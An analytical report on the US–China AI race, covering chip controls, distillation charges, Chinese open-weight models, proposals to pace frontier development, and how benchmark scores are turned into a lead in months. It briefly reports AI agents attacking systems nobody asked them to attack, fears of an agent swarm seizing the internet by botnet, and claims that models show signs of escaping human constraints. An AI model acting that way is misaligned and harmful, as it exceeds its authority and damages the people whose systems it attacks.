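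The argument holds only if compute is the main thing holding China back and the United States can withhold it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some support to the first point in 2024, when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies had a commanding lead and one in which China was competitive near the frontier. It wanted tighter chip controls to bring about the first.

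Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chip makers the energy and government support to develop faster. This is plausible, since a Chinese laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Washington's broad restrictions on AI chips, so Huawei would have had state support anyway. The disagreement is partly about timing, because controls could widen the lead for several years and shorten it later. That would be worthwhile if the decisive years are close, but not if the contest lasts for decades. The case for accepting a smaller lead later depends heavily on the belief that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins, which the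 Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises.

A wider gap would make new controls less urgent, but their supporters could also read it as proof that the existing ones worked. Amodei had also called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, so he, like Sacks in opposing regulation, kept his position despite a large change in the apparent lead. Unlike Sacks, he described a mechanism that evidence could count against. If Chinese developers kept pace for years with far fewer chips, compute would look less decisive than he thought. Kimi K3 might seem to show this, but Moonshot may have made up for missing chips in some other way.

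### Copying and theft

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The agencies wrote that the firms had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and an attempt to bridge the gap with American models.

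The published evidence doesn't establish the agencies' claim about how far Chinese progress depends on copying. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also released the original R1 before most of the listed models existed. It may have used them for later versions, and a mistake about dates doesn't show that the distillation accusation is false, but it does make the much stronger claim about dependence harder to accept.

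A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found evidence of distillation and disagreement about its importance. The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. A US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

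China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the day after the advisory. A spokesperson said that distillation was common practice worldwide and that American firms had themselves distilled Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Xinhua's fuller Chinese text, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds the spokesperson's complaint that American companies' regional bans were unfair contract terms that the security agencies were now endorsing. This defence answers the charge that distillation is illegitimate in itself, but not the agencies' more specific charge that firms used proxies to get around those bans. Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in talks in Chengdu that July. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but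 made no concrete commitments.

The agencies recommended, but did not require, that American firms detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. Binding security rules would go further. They matter more for theft than for distillation, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, while a distiller gets a partial imitation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. Reaching that level would probably take years and need government help.

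Such a rule would be oversight, and it would slow American developers somewhat, for example by limiting which employees could work directly with the weights. Its supporters accept that delay because they expect theft to help the follower much more than the delay would. A wider gap strengthens this argument, since a thief gains more from a model two years ahead than from one two months ahead.

The agencies' account also weakens the use of the gap as an argument against safety rules, since a rule that delays American models would delay the copies too. A firm that only copies can come close to the leader, but it needs something else to overtake it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. *America First*, a commentary on pacing, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives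 from the public capabilities of American models, but nobody in this dispute has published a convincing figure.

### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Chinese developers have already overtaken American ones in some uses. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. They compared these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen think the models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

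They also wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their evidence was a September report by an American developer that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, so this is weak evidence that the lead has disappeared. The safety concern is stronger, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A lead of five or six months gives defenders only that long to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes public.

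Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, records of which models a product contains, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bar would be much narrower than a national ban, since most private companies could keep using the models.

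Those companies had practical reasons for their choice. Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The committees agreed that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They also found that no American developer offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. When the committees questioned DoorDash in August, Chinese industry experts told the Global Times, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), that the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, but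 the point about costs follows from the committees' own finding.

The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A developer can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and Airbnb doesn't need Chinese engineers to maintain it. But hidden flaws may be harder to find in a model than in a radio, and replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system.

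This argument depends on Chinese models being close enough to the frontier, and cheap enough, for American companies to want them. If the gap in quality were much wider, fewer companies would use the models and there would be less dependence to prevent. But when the gap is narrow, a ban would take a good, cheap tool from American firms while their foreign competitors kept it, so opponents can argue that the ban would hurt American competitiveness.

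### Pacing

Some people cite the close race as a reason to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which describes their letter, recommended using talks with China to write guidelines and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.

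In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

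His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent an agreement. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not necessarily end the United States' lead.

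That depends on the third step or on a larger lead. A slowdown of a year or two among democratic countries would use up a lead of six to nine months if China continued at full speed. Amodei's support for export controls is consistent with this, since controls might give the companies time to work on safety. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China. He also proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He rejected a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

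Critics objected to the plan on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that is wrong, slowing the race may not be enough.

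A wider gap helps with the part of the plan that democratic countries can carry out alone, because they can delay longer without losing their lead. Its effect on an agreement with China is mixed. If China is far behind, it has little to offer in return for American restraint, but if it is close, it could undo that restraint by refusing to join. The closer China gets, the more valuable an agreement becomes and the more each side loses if the other cheats. In 2025, when most American commentators were calling for victory, an article in Lawfare had already treated DeepSeek's progress as a reason for cooperation.

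### What a country can do alone

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office for reviewing regulations under Barack Obama, thinks the United States need not wait for China before regulating AI. *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein 2026) starts with air pollution. It would be odd for America to put off having a Clean Air Act until China has one, because Americans benefit from cleaner American air whatever China does. AI companies can already be sued for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be just as odd to suspend those laws until China passed similar ones.

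He then imagines an AI Regulatory Commission that goes somewhat beyond existing law to protect property, cybersecurity and similar interests. He supports one if it protects against serious domestic risks, doesn't stifle desirable innovation and doesn't endanger American interests. A rule against AI cyberattacks, for instance, might backfire if it also held back AI that defends against them. Sacks could still invoke the gap under the last condition, by saying that any rule that shortens the lead endangers American interests. But he would then have to show what harm a particular rule does, and could no longer reject every rule just by pointing to China's inaction.

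The argument works best when the harm comes from the companies being regulated. A chatbot that gives American teenagers dangerous advice is a domestic problem, and a US law can cover any company that offers the chatbot there. The argument is weaker when someone can cause the same harm with a foreign model. Suppose that American models account for 90% of AI-assisted fraud and a US rule prevents half of that share, or 45% of the total. If fraudsters move to Chinese open-weight models until the American share is 40%, the same rule prevents only 20% of the total. The rule may itself encourage the move. A wider gap strengthens the case for acting alone against such harms, because foreign models are then poorer substitutes.

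Matt Reardon raised a different objection in reply to Sunstein's post. Many people in the AI debate believe that the first country past some threshold of capability could win everything, and that the same race carries a small chance of catastrophe for everyone. Air pollution has neither feature. Rules strong enough to address the catastrophe would directly affect the race, so Sunstein's domestic examples don't settle whether a country should adopt them alone. Still, part of the danger is domestic. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came from an American company, and better American rules might have stopped them without China's cooperation. But those rules couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from making the same mistake a few months later.

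### Talks with China, and China's own debate

That remaining danger is the reason for talks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged both governments to use their September meeting to define urgent safety concerns and share research. After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement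 in the written statements released afterwards.

A hotline is useful after an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and access to the top leadership, which would be an obstacle even if the two leaders trusted each other. The controls that make it easier for America to slow down may also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown. On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen opened, Washington said that it would restrict chip sales further. China's commerce ministry had said in September that it was willing to discuss AI risks, but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms.

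Some Chinese officials and scholars argue against caution by saying that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, much as an American opponent of regulation might. Others are more worried about the technology itself. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Qiushi is written mainly for the party's own officials, so the essay seems unlikely to be a trick to slow Washington down, though an American sceptic could point out that a country that is behind has an obvious interest in doing that. The essay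 isn't a law or a promise, and it doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers.

China's behaviour may also depend on how far behind its leaders think it is. Scott Singer and Sheehan argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing tended to tighten control over AI when it was confident about its technology and economy, and to loosen it when it feared falling behind. Much of that control concerned political content, so the pattern may not hold for catastrophic risks. If it does hold, Chinese regulators could become more cautious as the gap narrows, and American efforts to widen the gap could make them less cautious.

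## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

Sacks says that the United States is six to nine months ahead. Nobody can observe such a lead directly, so researchers have to work it out from when developers release their models and how those models score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

Raw scores aren't enough. In December 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2025), published test results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one set of maths problems but lost by 40% to 74% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI concluded that it trailed the leading American models, but didn't say by how many months. In May 2026 it did give a figure in months, for a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. (The centre is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

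### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The benchmarks ranged from advanced high-school maths to PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. CAISI committed to its list in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the results. It also included two tests whose questions aren't public, because a developer may have trained a model on public questions.

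CAISI then tried to test every model under the same conditions. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It gave the models the same basic tools. Because a model that can work for longer usually solves more of the tasks that take many steps, CAISI also capped the text each model could read and write, at one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cyber test and 500,000 for a second software test. Text that a model writes counts in full towards the cap, and text that it reads counts for much less.

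To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The models are the test-takers here, and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

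CAISI doesn't know θ or δ beforehand, so it uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large grid of models' results on tasks. A task that only a few strong models solve gets a high δ. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so the three maths tests together counted as much as the single cyber test. Because every task is on the same scale, the models didn't all need to take the same tests, and CAISI could use results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

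The formula is easier to work with when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. Since 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The two ratios differ because of rounding.

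The factor of 12.5 applies to GPT-5.5's odds of success, not its probability. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, DeepSeek's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance. On a task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 99%. A large difference in ability can therefore produce only a small difference in scores on an easy test, and the two models were within three percentage points of each other on all three maths benchmarks.

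The last step is to turn points into months. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and marks each country's frontier, the models that were more capable than any earlier model from that country. It can then look for the date when the American frontier was at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, according to *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That is eight and a half months later, and CAISI reported a lag of "about 8 months". It also fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models, and the American line was ahead by roughly the same amount.

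The lead in months depends on how fast American developers progress as well as on the scores. They took about eight months to get from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's. If they had taken four, the two models would still have been 460 points apart, but the lead would have been four months.

CAISI gave DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier had been rising by roughly 55 points a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests can matter far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with American models that were only two months old.

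In July, CAISI applied the method to GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on 16 June 2026. The model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag was about six months. The July calculation left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. Dropping a domain in which Chinese models do badly can shorten the measured lag by itself, so the July result isn't good evidence that the lead had shrunk by two months since the spring.

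### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. CAISI's version works with individual tasks and gives them all the same slope, while Epoch's works with a model's overall score on each benchmark and estimates a separate slope for each benchmark.

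Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 points, its expected score on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, increases from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it increases from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI separates models near that level better, but much weaker models all score close to zero on it and much stronger ones close to 100%.

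Epoch AI set the index's scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability rather than a particular skill. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and it uses the other two sources partly to limit this bias.

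To measure the gap between the countries, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day since 2023 and calculated how long it had been since the best American model last scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. On average Chinese models trailed by seven months, and the gap ranged from four months to 14. The 14-month gap came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The measured gap grew by a day every day until that point, and then dropped. Measuring on the day of a big Chinese release, as CAISI in effect does, therefore gives a smaller gap than measuring the day before.

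Epoch's data for that average end in December 2025. In a newer analysis, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch had earlier found this gap to be very similar to the gap between the two countries. If the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, China was probably no more than about four months behind.

The same analysis puts the average difference at eight points. Epoch AI has also estimated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take almost seven months, not four. The frontier may have sped up, or the timing of a few releases may have made the lag unusually short. The gap in points and the gap in months are different measurements, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

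The index is also less precise for a single model than the averages might suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, runs from 141.0 to 147.2 points, a width equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate. A three-year average is steadier but can't show whether the gap has changed recently.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All the figures so far are for the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

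Suppose the best American model scores 140 on 1 January 2026 and a new one scores 146 on 1 July, the day a Chinese model first reaches 140. The backward-looking gap on 1 July is six months. If Chinese models then gain one point a month, as the American ones did, they will reach 146 on 1 January 2027, and the forward-looking gap is also six months. If they gain only half a point a month, the forward-looking gap is 12 months, and at two points a month it is three. The backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's future speed.

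An estimate that China is eight months behind is based on past progress. China would match today's American models in eight months if its developers moved as fast as American ones did. They may be faster, since they can learn from what the leader has already done, or slower, if they are short of chips.

### Releases that come in jumps

A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Developers release a model every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and a new Chinese model usually scores between two of those steps. The Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares three ways of dealing with this, using Kimi K3 as the example. Epoch hadn't yet published an index score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available results.

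| Method | Comparison for Kimi K3 | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American model above | GPT-5.4-Pro, early March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nearest American model below | GPT-5.3-Codex, early February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Fitted trend lines | All frontier models in each country | 6.1 months |

Using the nearest model above K3, much as Epoch's daily calculation does, tends to make the gap too small, because American developers probably passed K3's level some time before they released something better. Using the nearest model below tends to make the gap too large, because that model was weaker than K3.

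Trend lines avoid having to choose between the two. They also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and on this index scaling01's lines never met. But a line drawn through many releases responds slowly to a real change. If K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, the 6.1-month estimate would partly reflect a period that had already ended. scaling01 prefers the lines but acknowledges they could be unfair to K3, and says later Chinese releases will show whether it was an outlier.

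Extending the lines also gives an estimate of the forward-looking gap. scaling01 put Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026, at about 161 points and projected that Chinese models would reach that score on 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, or a little under eight months after K3's. The 90% range for the date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, but it treats the score of 161 as exact, although scaling01 gave a range of 158 to 166. People can use the same data to claim that China is four or 11 months behind.

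### One number for ability

Both indexes rest on the assumption that one number can represent a model's ability. There is a reasonable case for this, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single number can predict results quite accurately. In an example from scaling01, Anthropic's version of the index predicted that Claude 3 Opus would score slightly under 50% on a test of graduate-level science, and the model scored 50.4%.

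Overall scores can also fail to predict results on individual benchmarks. In CAISI's evaluation, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 points, about 200 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should have had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task. But DeepSeek scored slightly higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Opus 4.6's higher overall score came from tests like PortBench and abstract reasoning, where it led by 16 or 17 percentage points. DeepSeek was apparently much closer to the frontier in maths than in programming, which the single lag of eight months does not show.

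CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A legislator worried about cyberattacks needs the cyber figure. Another model with the same overall score could be weaker in cyber and stronger elsewhere. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that each benchmark is more sensitive to some abilities than to others, so the overall score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch warns that its index can give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

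A score also depends on how the testers ran the model. On the maths tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt written by Z.AI, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is in ordinary use.

Finally, these methods count a country as having an ability only from the day a developer releases a model that has it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from February would lengthen the American lead. But Chinese developers presumably also use their models internally before release, so correcting only the American dates would exaggerate the lead.

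## Why published estimates of the same gap disagree

Two news stories, both based on real test results, gave different impressions of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared with American models. One day after the model's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the model had scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

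The hacking scores came from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Most of the estimates in months came from scaling01, who calculated several in one article, so political differences between analysts can't explain the spread. Raschka added another in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using a second index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

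| Measure | Calculated by | Kimi K3 or Chinese models against American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| The same index, trend lines | scaling01 | 2.9 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 95 days behind when K3's weights came out |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest models | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
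| Forecast for reaching Mythos Preview's Epoch score | scaling01 | 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch |
| ExploitBench, a hacking test | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% against an average of 76% |

The forecast concerns the future and the other rows concern the past, so it doesn't contradict them. Its lower figure comes from extending Moonshot's own trend, and its higher figure comes from extending the trend for all leading Chinese models. The lower figure comes to a little over five months, counted from K3's launch in July.

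### Which tests count

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Kimi K3 is very good at both. It scored between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which gives the estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Its preliminary Epoch score also depended on mathematics, where it did worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2-Pro, which was seven months old.

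scaling01 prefers the Epoch index because it takes account of how hard each benchmark is, and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair, but everyday usefulness is what a company choosing a model wants to know about. A government worried about scientific or military uses would learn more from the Epoch index.

The same choice produced an even larger disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI put the model about eight months behind, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it only 2.2 months behind because it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. It still scored well below the index's leader, GPT-5.5, with 52 points to 60 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

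Estimates of the gap can differ by months even on a single index. Before Epoch had results for K3, scaling01 predicted K3's Epoch score from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. A direct calculation from the first benchmark results gave 155.5. At Epoch's usual rate of 14 points a year, the difference equals about 2.4 months. The 90% interval around the direct score is 4.3 points wide, or almost four months. The published range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the choice of comparison model, not the uncertainty in K3's score.

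Developers' own scores add another problem, because they choose which tests to publish. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four tested vision or agent skills. None tested cyber skills, biology or the handling of very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. Even if all the scores are accurate, they can't show that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8. The government test a week later covered one of the missing subjects, and K3 did badly on it.

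The first numbers to circulate after a model launch are usually the developer's, and commentators tend to draw conclusions before better numbers arrive. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. This was slightly overstated, because outsiders could already use the model through Moonshot's online service.

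### Public and private questions

A follower's model can look closer to the frontier than it is if its training data contained the test questions (contamination) or if the developer tuned it for a well-known test.

*How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. Open models were about eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks may mean that public tests overstate how good open models are, but it doesn't prove this, since the private tests may also cover harder or different skills. A better check is to give the same models a new edition of an exam they have already taken, as long as the two editions are equally hard.

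Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Fable 5 at 1574. AA-Briefcase is a fully private test in which models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of input files. Contamination can't easily explain K3's result, although this kind of office work is close to the agent tasks at which it was already strong.

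Outsiders can't inspect the questions in a private test or rerun it, so readers have to trust the tester instead of the developer.

### Why percentage gaps shrink near the top

Some analysts express the lead as a percentage. This figure can fall even when the models' underlying abilities stay equally far apart.

Suppose the leader scores 90% on a test and the follower 80%. The leader's odds of success are 90 to 10, or 9, and the follower's are 80 to 20, or 4, so the leader's odds are 2.25 times as high. Now suppose both models' odds rise by the same factor and the leader reaches 98%. Its odds are now 98 to 2, or 49. The ratio is still 2.25, so the follower's odds are 49/2.25, or about 21.8, and its score is 21.8/22.8, or about 95.6%.

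The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2.4, but on CAISI's ability scale it is about 141 points in both cases, and the follower still makes about twice as many mistakes as the leader. The same effect makes K3's gap of 44 percentage points in hacking scores look large, because a given difference in ability produces the widest gap in scores near the middle of the percentage scale. On tasks easy enough for the American models to score 98%, the same odds ratio would give K3 about 88%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

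Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, published the best-known percentages. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

Neither article gives the scores behind these percentages, so readers can't tell how much of the fall is real. If the leader started at 80% and the follower 15% lower, at 68%, the leader would have to reach about 96.5% for the relative gap to shrink to 3% with no change in the ratio of their odds. If the top American score rose that much during the year, the 100% ceiling could explain the whole fall, but if it hardly moved, Chinese models really did catch up on that test.

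China Daily also cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg's figure was 9% two months later. The difference must come mostly from what the two organisations measured, since the lead probably didn't triple in the spring.

A percentage gap means even less when the score is a chess-style rating, which has no natural zero. K3's rating on AA-Briefcase is 31 points, or 2%, below Fable 5's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Fable 5 should win about 54% of direct comparisons. If Artificial Analysis added 1,000 points to every model's rating, that expected win rate would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.2%.

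### Unreleased models, cost and chips

All the estimates for K3 compare it with American models that outsiders could test. scaling01 thought Anthropic and OpenAI had probably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 by July and were holding them back, partly because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. Counting these models would have lengthened the lead, but nobody outside the two companies could have said by how much.

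Testers also treat safeguards differently. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. That is the right choice for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates the gap in what an attacker could do with the models. An attacker would have to get past the American models' safeguards, whereas K3 attempted the attacks without safeguards getting in the way.

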